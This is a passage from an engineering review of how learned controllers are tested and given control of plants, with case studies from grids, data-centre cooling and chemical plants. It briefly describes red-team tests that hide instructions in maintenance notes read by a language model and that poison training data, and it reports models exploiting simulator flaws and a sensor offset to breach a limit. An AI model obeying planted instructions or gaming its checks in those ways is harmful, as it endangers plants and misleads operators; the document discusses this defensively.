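Power-system protection is a good test of all three policies, because relays have to act within a fraction of a second and both kinds of error can do serious harm. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection and Control* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023), a survey by a working group of relay engineers, separates existing applications from emerging ones. Neither of its two existing examples makes the original decision to trip.

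One protection scheme uses a neural network after a relay trips. When lightning causes a short circuit on one of a line's three conductors, the relay can open that conductor alone. The other two stay live and can induce enough voltage to keep a "secondary" arc burning. If the breaker recloses before the arc goes out, the reclosing fails. The network detects when the arc has gone out, so the breaker doesn't have to rely on a fixed wait. If the network signals too early, the conventional relay has to trip again. If it never signals, the conductor stays open longer than necessary. Either error can strain the grid, but the conventional relay still detects faults.

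The other existing example uses a hybrid of AI methods to choose settings for distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is. A relay's fastest zone should stop short of the end of the line, because a relay whose zone reaches too far trips for faults that another breaker should clear. Using AI to choose these settings is level B1 in TR 5469's scheme. The resulting relay is conventional, and an engineer can check its settings by calculation before installing them. A company that bans learned models from the trip itself could still use one to choose settings.

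The emerging applications, which are closer to the trip decision, include detecting faint faults such as the fallen conductor and locating faults from the waves they send along a line. In one example, locating faults this way requires a million or more samples a second. Test data for these applications are a weakness. In one study in the survey, on classifying grid disturbances, the training set held 3,495 simulated events of seven types, while the set of real events held 81 of only two types. Even a classifier that got all 81 right could have a true error rate of up to 3.6%, at 95% confidence. That rate is well short of SIL 2 performance, and showing by testing alone that a classifier meets the higher bands would take impractically long.

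False trips are harder still to limit, because healthy conditions vastly outnumber faults. The survey's detector for faint faults gives a relative probability, so an engineer would have to choose a threshold before using it to trip a breaker. Suppose such a detector assesses a local line once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in one of every 100,000 assessments of a healthy line. Over a year's 525,600 assessments, it would cause about five false trips. If the line has one real faint fault every two years and the detector finds 90% of them, it would cause nearly 12 false trips for each useful one. If each trip cuts off 2,000 customers for an hour while the line is inspected, the false trips would cause over 10,000 customer-hours of outages a year. Reducing them to one every ten years would require an error rate of about one in five million.

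On the high-voltage grid, a single false trip just after a real fault could be worse than all of these. Suppose four parallel lines carry 300 megawatts each and can carry 450. A fault removes one, and the other three rise safely to 400. If a model then misclassifies the disturbance as a second fault and trips another line, the remaining two have to carry 600 each, and their own protection may disconnect them. A false trip is more likely at such a moment, because a grid that has just lost a line is more likely to differ from the conditions in the model's training data. If all the lines use copies of the same model, the copies could make the same error at once.

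Engineers can restrict the model's trip without weakening the conventional one:

trip = conventional relay OR (learned model AND simple check)

The check might require a small imbalance between the three conductors' currents, or block the model for a few seconds after any other line has tripped. It will make the detector miss some real faults, but the company detected none of these faults before. Hu and colleagues list progressive implementation, tests of the main risk scenarios and redundancy in case of failure among their criteria for accepting AI in the field. The company could introduce the faint-fault detector gradually by having it only raise an alarm at first, with the operator sending a crew. On days of extreme fire risk, when twenty minutes with a live conductor in dry grass may be worse than several needless outages, the company might also let the detector trip the local line.

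## The evidence needed before a model is given control

An electricity company that first uses a faint-fault detector only to raise alarms can see how it performs before letting it trip a line. Engineers can test a learned controller in similar steps. They can try it on old records, then in a simulator, then with the plant's own control hardware, and then in shadow mode. After that, the model can act with an operator approving each action, and finally control a small part of the plant unaided. Each step tests something different, so a good result at one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

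### Replay, simulation and hardware tests

In historical replay, engineers feed old data to the model and compare its outputs with what happened. This is a strong test for a demand forecaster, because a forecast from last March would have had little effect on how much water people used. Three years of hourly records give about 26,000 forecasts to check. The engineers should hold back a full year for the test instead of scattered hours, since a model trained on demand at 2 pm and 4 pm can estimate demand at 3 pm without having learned much.

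Replay tests a model only on conditions that have already occurred. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% during the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020 across the area of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 American states. A forecasting model could have performed perfectly in a replay of 2017 to 2019 and still forecast demand poorly that spring.

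A simulator can create conditions that the records lack. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes assumes in its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) that reinforcement learning needs a simulator, because plant measurements alone rarely cover operation near the equipment's upper limits. The guidelines, which cover refineries and chemical plants, also require engineers to verify the simulator fully. One way is to feed it recorded commands from a period not used to build it, then compare the levels it predicts with the gauge readings.

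Reinforcement learning makes errors in the simulator more dangerous, because training searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only in the simulator. If a simulated valve closes instantly, the model may learn to leave it open until the last moment. Engineers can guard against this by varying the quantities they are unsure of, such as trying valve closing times from 15 to 30 seconds, and accepting the model only if it works across the whole range.

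Even successful tests may not persuade a company to hand over control. Walter and colleagues describe a method, partly based on machine learning, for choosing which customers to disconnect when the grid is overloaded. A storm in 2022 had left the grid operator PJM with 16 simultaneous transmission outages, but its tools and procedures were suited to a single failure and a single exceeded limit. The method passed its tests, but a later internal discussion suggested that operators would still have to check each plan before sending it to a transmission company.

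In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real PLC, limiter and network to a simulated plant. This finds faults that a pure simulation leaves out. Suppose the model sends a level of 4.10 metres as 410, and the PLC reads it as 410 metres. The limiter cuts every such request to 4.5 metres, so the tank stays nearly full all day and no alarm sounds. Engineers can also cut the network in the middle of a command and time the handover to the fallback controller. The valves and pipes are still simulated. Because the hardware runs in real time, the test suits short, deliberately difficult cases better than long runs.

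### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, engineers can use live data to check whether readings arrive late, how often the model outputs commands outside its limits, and whether its accuracy is drifting. Because nobody carries out those commands, engineers can't observe how they would have affected the plant.

Shadow mode hides errors that build up, because the operators unknowingly correct them every hour. Suppose the hill tank's model tends to recommend a set point 5 cm below the current level. The operators hold the tank at 4.0 metres, so the log fills with recommendations of 3.95 metres, and each difference looks trivial. If the model were in control, it would start each hour from the level it had produced the hour before, and after ten hours the tank would be down to 3.5 metres.

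A high rate of agreement with the operators is limited evidence that a model should be given control. A model that agrees with them 95% of the time still disagrees for 438 hours a year. Any savings or added danger from its decisions must come from those hours, and the log doesn't show what would have happened in them if the model had been in control.

Other equipment would also respond to the model. If 12 tanks on one main each have a model that schedules filling for 2 am, when electricity is cheap, pressure readings stay normal while the models run in shadow mode. Once the models are in control, all 12 tanks draw water together and the pressure drops.

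### Estimating the missing outcomes

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records of one controller to estimate how another would have performed. The simplest, importance sampling, gives extra weight to occasions when the operators happened to do what the model would have done. Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the operators choose action a in plant state x, and π(a|x) the probability that the model does. With n recorded decisions and results rᵢ, such as the cost of each evening's pumping, the model's estimated average result is

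(1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Suppose that on 1,000 similar evenings the operators kept the set point at 4.0 metres 900 times and raised it to 4.4 metres 100 times. The model would always choose 4.4. The 900 evenings get a weight of zero and the other 100 a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the estimate is the average cost of those 100 evenings.

The method fails if the operators never did what the model would do. If their procedures forbid anything above 4.2 metres, for example, the records contain no evening at 4.4. The method can also give wrong results if the operators acted for reasons missing from the records. They may have chosen 4.4 metres only when a colleague had warned them that a main was about to close, and the method would then attribute the trouble that followed to the set point.

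Long sequences are harder still to evaluate, because the weights multiply. If the operators' choice matches the model's in half of all hours, independently each hour, a day on which all 24 choices match occurs on average once in 2²⁴ days, or about 46,000 years. Some methods avoid this by filling in the missing outcomes with a fitted model of the plant, but then engineers must show that the fitted model is right. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for single decisions with prompt results.

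A company can improve its records in advance by having operators choose the set point at random between 3.9 and 4.1 metres for a few weeks. The records will then cover that whole range, and no unrecorded reason will have influenced the choices.

### Supervised trials and limited live control

In a supervised trial, the plant finally acts on the model's recommendations, but an operator approves or refuses each one first, so the results reflect the operator and the model together. If operators refuse the eight worst of 500 recommendations, the plant's records will show no problems. Engineers should keep the refused recommendations, run them in the simulator, and count any that would have breached a limit as failures of the model.

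The trial can also test whether the model suits the control room. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists qualities that staff look for in a new tool, including accuracy, a clear message, and the ability to take manual control when the tool malfunctions. Engineers can test manual control by having operators take over without warning on a quiet afternoon, but they can't schedule a real emergency. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a person may never perform one in their career, so a three-month trial will probably include none of them.

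Limited live control is the first step in which the model's actions determine its next inputs, hour after hour, without anyone approving them. For the hill tank, the company might start with a range of 3.9 to 4.1 metres. It could toss a coin each Monday to choose between the model and conventional control, which would help separate the model's effect from the weather's. The result would support an operating envelope (the range of plant conditions and commands for which the company approves the model) no wider than the range tried, because a good month at 4.1 metres is weak evidence about how the model would perform at 4.5 metres.

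Before the trial, the engineers should write down what will count as a failure, for example any trip, any action by the limiter or any unplanned takeover by an operator. If they decide afterwards, they may be tempted to blame an awkward event on a bad sensor and leave it out.

### How much failure-free running proves

Suppose a trial ends without a failure. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

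exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / T

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 12 comparable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 26,280 | 3 years | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 28.5 years |

For jobs that a model does only occasionally, engineers can count occasions instead of hours. The Liaison Council describes a refinery where operators switch to a new crude oil roughly every three days and spend about half a day adjusting more than ten settings each time. A model that did this for a year would make about 120 switches. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 / 120, or 2.5% per switch, which may be too high if a bad switch can damage equipment.

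Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similarly discouraging result by a different method. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is only 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically last a million hours only if they more or less believed this before the test.

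That belief would need its own evidence, and a supplier's good record provides only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and that figure assumes that the new plant resembles the old ones.

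Fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a long run without failures before the fix is weaker evidence about the program afterwards.

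Testing alone cannot provide enough evidence for the most demanding reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

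Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that software takes in ten readings a second and that each test takes a tenth of a second. If the software needed only one reading an hour and each test took the same time, the expected testing time would fall to 31.7 years. They regarded such slow systems as outside their subject, but a model that chooses a set point once an hour is one of them. To rule out one failure in 100,000 hours, engineers would need 300,000 hourly decisions, which a fast simulator could produce in about eight hours. The result would apply to the plant only as far as the simulator matches it. The cases would also have to occur in realistic proportions, and the engineers would need a reliable way to judge whether each decision was right.

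Engineers disagree about how much effort to spend on quantifying software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in all of them. Where it is possible, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for systems at SIL 4, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini's results are compatible with Ashmore's view when the target is modest. A company can reasonably hope to show that a set-point model fails less than once a year, so it makes sense to design the plant to need no more reliability than that.

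### How outside protection changes the burden

Suppose the company will tolerate an overflow of the small chemical tank once in 10,000 years. If nothing stood between the model's mistakes and an overflow, the model would need 30,000 years of failure-free running to support that target. The company can instead add independent protection layers, safeguards that work even if the controller and the other safeguards have failed. One layer might be a limiter with its own gauge and valve, and the other a trip with a different gauge and valve. If each fails one time in 100 when needed, then

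overflows a year = demands a year × 0.01 × 0.01

A demand is an occasion when the level rises so far that a layer has to act. The company can accept one demand a year, because 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 is 1 in 10,000. Three unit-years without a demand support that rate. A unit-year is one tank running for one year, so the test takes three years with one tank or three months with 12 comparable tanks. If the model causes one demand during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 unit-years, or nearly five months with 12 tanks.

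The allowance has to cover every cause of a demand. If worn valves and human errors already cause one every two years, the model may cause only one every two years, so the test has to last twice as long. The layers must also be rarely needed. If the model pushes the tank to its limit every day, the limiter has become part of normal control, and the company should no longer count it as a separate layer in this calculation.

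"Comparable" is also a hard condition to meet. The Liaison Council requires a separate assessment for each plant, even for copies of the same model. Twelve tanks that share a supply may all perform well for the same reason, and a test over three summer months provides little evidence about frozen pipes. A company that pools results needs to explain why the differences between its tanks don't matter, and it should probably spread the test over a year.

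IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants, caps what a company may claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not built to the standard's requirements for safety systems. The company may not assume that such a system causes dangerous demands less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or claim that it reduces risk more than tenfold as a protection layer. One demand a year is well within the first cap. The second cap applies if the limiter runs on the ordinary control system. The company must then assume that the limiter fails one time in ten, so the model's allowance shrinks to one demand in ten years, which takes 30 unit-years to support.

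A shared sensor does more damage. Suppose both layers are properly built safety systems but read the same gauge, and that the gauge accounts for half of each layer's failures. On 0.5% of demands the gauge disables both layers at once. The remaining parts of each layer fail on another 0.5%, so the probability that both layers fail is about

0.005 + 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005

This is 50 times the original figure of 0.0001. The model may now cause only one demand in 50 years, and supporting that claim would take 150 unit-years of operation without a failure. Even that test would not help a company using an ordinary control system, because IEC 61511 does not let the company claim better than one demand in 11 years, so it has to install a second gauge.

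The sum no longer holds if the model also reads the shared gauge. A gauge that sticks at a low reading makes the model overfill the tank and prevents both layers from acting. If it sticks this way once in 20 years, the tank overflows about once in 20 years, 500 times as often as the company will tolerate. The three-month test on 12 tanks would still have an 86% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Adding a second learned model is a poor substitute for a separate layer. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Suppose 1% of days are difficult, and two models each make a mistake on half of those days and no others. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one day in 40,000, but because the same days are difficult for both, they are both wrong on one day in 400. The Liaison Council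 therefore gives no credit for redundancy between learned models and assesses a group of them as a single component.

### Unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks

The failure-rate bound holds only if operating conditions resemble those in the test. Engineers therefore need to know whether the model, or software running alongside it, can detect conditions outside the operating envelope. A range check detects a pressure higher than any previously recorded but misses new combinations of familiar values, such as summer demand at a winter temperature. Engineers therefore often add a measure of how far the whole set of readings lies from the training data.

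To test such a detector fairly, they can leave one kind of condition out of its training. For the hill tank, they might remove every heatwave, set the detector's threshold on ordinary days, then count how many heatwave hours it flags. They should repeat this with burst mains, missing readings and stuck gauges. They should also count false alarms, because a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary hours will hand the tank to the fallback controller about 88 times a year. Even a good score doesn't show that the detector will catch kinds of novelty they didn't test.

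Trouble-free operation is even weaker evidence that a model can withstand an attacker, who can wait for a vulnerable moment and then choose the input that does the most harm. Security testers should try to mislead the model with false readings that stay within their normal ranges. They can also try to replace the model's file with an altered one, and to use the model's account to write to equipment it should not control. For a language model, they should hide instructions in the maintenance notes it reads. They should run these tests on the hardware-in-the-loop rig, where a successful attack moves only a simulated valve.

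An attack can also start before the model is installed. Walter and colleagues include data poisoning, the manipulation of a model through its training data, among the risks for grid companies. Engineers can corrupt a small part of a copy of the data, retrain the model on it, and see whether their checks detect the change and how far the model's commands shift. The Japanese guidelines don't cover cyber security, so a company that follows them needs a separate security assessment.

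### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The results of these tests may not by themselves justify giving the model control. An assurance case organises them into a claim about safety, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to neglect. For example, 99% accuracy on the test data supports a claim about overflows only if someone explains how the model's errors on the other 1% would have affected the tank.

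Engineers can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build such a case for a learned model. Its six stages cover the model's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. The engineers start with the hazards of the whole system, so they decide what the tank must never do before they decide what the model must do. If a later stage exposes a gap, they revise the earlier ones.

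The Japanese guidelines also work down through three levels of quality. "Quality in use" is what the whole system must achieve, "external quality" is what the model's output must achieve, and "internal quality" covers the data, training, software and upkeep. In the guidelines' example of a model that optimises a plant's operation, the system must not push equipment beyond its safe specifications, so the model must keep its recommended settings within the corresponding range. Engineers have to test the model before it enters service, even if it uses reinforcement learning and its developers expect it to keep improving in use.

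How strict the requirements are depends on how much harm a misjudgement could do and how much people are involved, much like the two questions that decide how strictly to govern a model. The Liaison Council uses levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for avoiding risk. This simplified version of its table leaves out a special case for minor harm that people can easily avoid:

| Worst harm from a misjudgement | Output acts directly | A person confirms the output | Output only informs a person's decision |
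|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least 100 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing medical care, or at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full assessment means working out the safety integrity level (SIL) of the whole protective system. The company may assign no more than SIL 1 to the learned model itself, and must redesign the system if the model would need more. Suppose an overflow of the hill tank would do 5 million yen of damage to gardens. The model is at level 0.1 while it only informs the operator, but the company needs a full assessment before letting it act directly. If a proven, separate switch reliably prevents the overflow, the model drops to level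 0. Under this scheme, a company therefore gains more from adding separate protection than from improving the model, which is sensible because it is hard to prove that a model is better.

The guidelines have weaknesses as a basis for a case. The table does not account for how likely a misjudgement is, and the levels below 1 have no numerical failure rates. The guidelines' method comes from the 2020 first edition of a general guideline by AIST, a Japanese research institute. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) is the English version of the third edition, so a company should check what has changed since the first.

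The following fragment shows how a case might support one claim about the chemical tank, that the model causes no more than one demand a year on the protective layers. The figures are invented.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests include the conditions that could overfill the tank | Engineers listed the hazardous combinations of inflow, valve condition and raw material, then matched test cases to each | 240 combinations, with simulated cases for the 90 missing from the records | A condition that nobody listed, such as a new upstream pump |
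| The simulator is accurate enough | It predicted real levels from commands that nobody had used to build it | A largest error of 4 cm in six months, against a safety margin of 20 cm | Valve wear since the recordings |
| The model behaves in service as it did in the tests | The same version ran on comparable tanks within the same limits | Three unit-years with no demand on either layer | A change to the model, or tanks that differ in an important way |
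| Unfamiliar conditions don't leave the model in control | A detector hands the tank to the fallback controller | It flagged 19 of 20 kinds of condition left out of its training | The one kind it missed, or an attacker who stays below its threshold |

An assessor should probably start with the last column. The detector missed one of the 20 kinds of condition, so the engineers need to find out what the model does then and whether the limiter catches it. If the missed condition is a stuck gauge that the limiter also reads, the case fails, however good the other three rows are. If it is a brief loss of weather data, the company may be able to accept it.

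The case also has to name people who will keep the evidence current. At PJM, a volunteer team built a model to forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids, and in tests it performed exceptionally well for some of the connections. Walter and colleagues recount that PJM planned to put it into service but cancelled the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model.

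## Plants and networks where models have been given control

PJM's cancelled forecasting model is fairly typical of AI projects on power grids. Cassiadoro and colleagues reported in 2021 that most of the AI methods proposed for grids had never been used in practice. Learned models have gone further in cooling systems and process plants, where several companies let them change set points or move valves without anyone approving each command. Most public information about these cases comes from the companies that sell or run the models. Companies are less likely to publicise failed trials, so the published cases can't show how often such projects succeed.

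### Google's data-centre cooling

The cooling system announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) at first only made recommendations, and Google's data-centre managers decided whether to act on them. Google tested it at a live data centre with the recommendations switched on and off, according to *Machine Learning Reduces Google Data Center Cooling Bill* (ACHR News, 2016). Google reported that it cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced the site's overhead (all energy not used by the computers) by 15%. If a site uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut saves 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6% of its electricity.

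In August 2018 Google announced that it had moved to closed-loop control of data centre cooling. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) write that the operators suggested the change because carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. That is a good reason to automate the task, but it doesn't show that the operators' approval was unnecessary. Gamble and Gao don't report how many recommendations the operators had refused, which would have been better evidence.

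Every five minutes, the software takes readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in Google's cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints. Before carrying out the actions, the data centre's own control system checks them against a separate set of constraints. This local check doesn't depend on the cloud software, but an action based on a wrong sensor reading could still pass both checks.

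Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including this double check. The software also discards any action in which it has low confidence. If the model breaks a constraint, the control system automatically and gradually returns to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules then take over. Gamble and Gao explain how these handovers should work but don't report any case where one was needed, so their account is weak evidence of how well the handovers work in practice.

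Google also kept the model within a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, and accepted smaller savings. By Google's own figures, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% below nine months later. A historical baseline can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes at the sites, and it makes the 30% hard to compare with the 40% from the on-and-off test in 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was by then managing the cooling at several data centres by itself.

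### Controlled trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account, including what went wrong. The team came from Google, its AI company DeepMind, and Trane, which provides building-management systems. They tested a reinforcement-learning controller at two chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

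The model could change 12 things every five minutes. They included the chillers' temperature set points, between 40 and 52°F, as well as the flow through the pumps and the number of cooling towers running. It had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the readings that resulted. The software could enforce the first kind exactly, by discarding any command that broke one. For the second kind it had to predict the readings. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each made a prediction, and for an upper limit the software accepted a command only if

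average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the upper limit on a water temperature is 45°F. The software adds the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions to their average and rejects the command if the total is above the limit. If the average is 44.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the total is 44.7 and the command passes. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the total is 45.2 and the software rejects the command. The rule leaves a wider safety margin when the predictions differ more, but it gives no protection when all ten networks make the same mistake. The building-management system therefore ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it to the equipment.

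The model could not control the plant until someone operating the building-management system flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the model broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command. The developers or Trane could also switch the model off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the model could resume.

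At each site, the model and the conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover and compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The model used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, and it kept to the constraints about as well as the conventional controller. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder for the model to show savings. The figures come from the developers, but alternating the days makes them much stronger evidence than a comparison with past years would be.

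Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when equipment running near capacity left the model fewer choices. The tests took place as the seasons changed, so a company would want more evidence before relying on the model through a heatwave. Savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data may have improved the model, but that software fixes or autumn weather may also have helped. Google attributed the rise in savings from 12% to 30% at its data centres to more data, but similar factors could also explain that rise.

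*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they were field experiments, not a broad rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case, because a controller could also rely on prediction alone. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one Google used there. Whether a controller uses reinforcement learning or prediction alone matters little to a gating rule, since either kind of model can choose a bad command.

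### What went wrong in the buildings

The most instructive fault was that the networks' predictions did not depend on the commands. The conventional controller followed fixed rules, so many of its commands never changed in the historical data. The networks learned to predict energy use accurately from the other readings, such as the weather and the cooling load, but their predictions were useless for choosing between commands.

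An ordinary accuracy score would have missed this fault. The team found it by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. At low load, for example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one. The team compiled a few dozen such relationships and relied mainly on the combined score when deciding whether to deploy a new model. To correct the fault, the team gave the networks fewer inputs and eventually trained them only on data from periods when the model had been in control, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much data.

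The team had to experiment on live plants to get such data. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 on each day it was in control, the model tried a command that met the constraints and looked promising but uncertain. The team also retrained the model every day, so it changed during the trial. The outside checks made this easier to defend.

The engineers wrote ordinary rules for choosing how many chillers to run instead of leaving that important decision to the model. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the choice required looking two hours ahead, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Some sensors also caused problems because they stuck or reported in different units from the constraints. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted command, so the conventional controller took over while the team worked out with Trane which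 constraints to relax.

One behaviour that Luo and colleagues count as an improvement may have been unsafe. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The model learned to set the chiller to 47°F, so that the pipe's sensor read 45°F. This saved energy safely if the pipe's sensor was accurate, but if that sensor read 2°F low, the water was really at 47°F and the model had learned to exceed the limit. The model had no way to tell which sensor was wrong, though a technician could have checked with a third thermometer.

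### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has used a learned model to do more than choose set points. It developed a reinforcement-learning method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and tested it in 2019 on a training rig in which water flows through three tanks in turn. The method had to control the level in the lowest tank while devices randomly disturbed the flow. This task resembles controlling the hill tank, except that a town depends on the hill tank.

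The next site was a working chemical plant owned by JSR, where a distillation column separated two substances with similar boiling points. The column had to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping its liquid at the right level, and rain or snow could upset it by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional controllers could not cope, so operators chose the valve openings and entered them by hand. Yokogawa (2022) announced that its model had done this job for 35 days in January and February 2022, setting the valve openings directly.

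Yokogawa trained the model on a simulator built from the plant's design information. The companies then checked it against live data and past operating data, including how it would have behaved when problems occurred, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. JSR evaluated the safety of the arrangement. During the trial the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. The project took 18 months. The sequence of tests was sound, but the companies published only the questions they asked, without pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how well the model had to perform.

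Everything the column produced met the specification, and people had to do little more than monitor it. By the calculation used for failure-free trials, 840 hours without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3 / 840 per hour, or about one failure every 12 days. Those hours alone would be a poor basis for permanent adoption. The companies evidently wanted more evidence too, because they resumed the test after a maintenance shutdown and ran it for almost a year in all.

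In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR's business, formally adopted the model. Yokogawa (2023) reports that nobody observed any problems, even though outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. A year without failures lowers the upper bound to about three failures a year, which may be acceptable for a column with separate interlocks. But the announcement does not define a problem or say how often an operator intervened or an interlock was triggered. The bound does not cover any such events that the companies did not count as problems.

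The companies also reported 40% lower steam use and CO₂ emissions than under manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant as a whole saved a smaller share. The comparison doesn't show how the model would perform against a better conventional controller, although the companies maintain that no conventional controller could do the job. No outside organisation appears to have checked these figures.

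According to Yokogawa, the same model still worked after the plant made modifications during the shutdown. This supports keeping the model only through changes of a similar kind and size. If the plant had replaced a valve with a much larger one, for instance, the same opening would have let through more liquid, and the engineers would have had to repeat at least the simulator tests.

The fallback is the weakest part of the arrangement. No conventional controller could run the column, so the obvious fallback is an operator working the valves by hand. Yokogawa says a benefit of the model is that highly experienced operators no longer have to do this around the clock, and an ENEOS manager pointed out that such operators are retiring. Both are good reasons to want the model, but they also mean that an operator who has to take over from it in five years may never have steadied the column by hand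 in a snowstorm. Google's system avoids this problem because it falls back on conventional rules, which don't depend on an operator staying in practice.

### Several models in one gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment in October 2025, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated models control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. A liquid containing amines absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the liquid. The plant has to circulate enough amine to purify the gas, but any excess wastes steam and pumping power.

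Yokogawa again trained the models in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system and its existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core process. In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, power use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened manually far less. These are the vendor's figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

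The phased introduction is a strength because engineers can watch one section before adding the next. But this system, unlike the column's, uses several models that trained together. If operators switch off one, the others have to work alongside manual or conventional control, which may respond differently from the missing model. Engineers can test this in the simulator by removing each model in turn. Yokogawa's announcement does not mention such a test or list the valves and set points that the models can change.

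### Power grids: mostly simulation

Grid operators keep voltages within a narrow band, often 95% to 105% of the intended value, by adjusting generators and transformers. Researchers have trained models to do this since at least 2019, when *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues) reported promising results on a simulated network of 14 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect.

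Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, tested much larger networks and addressed concerns that grid operators had raised. Several members of the team worked for ISO New England, which runs the grid in six American states. The team trained a model on ISO New England's grid model, simplified to about 1,200 buses, with 20 different line outages. They then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltage violations with one round of commands in every new case.

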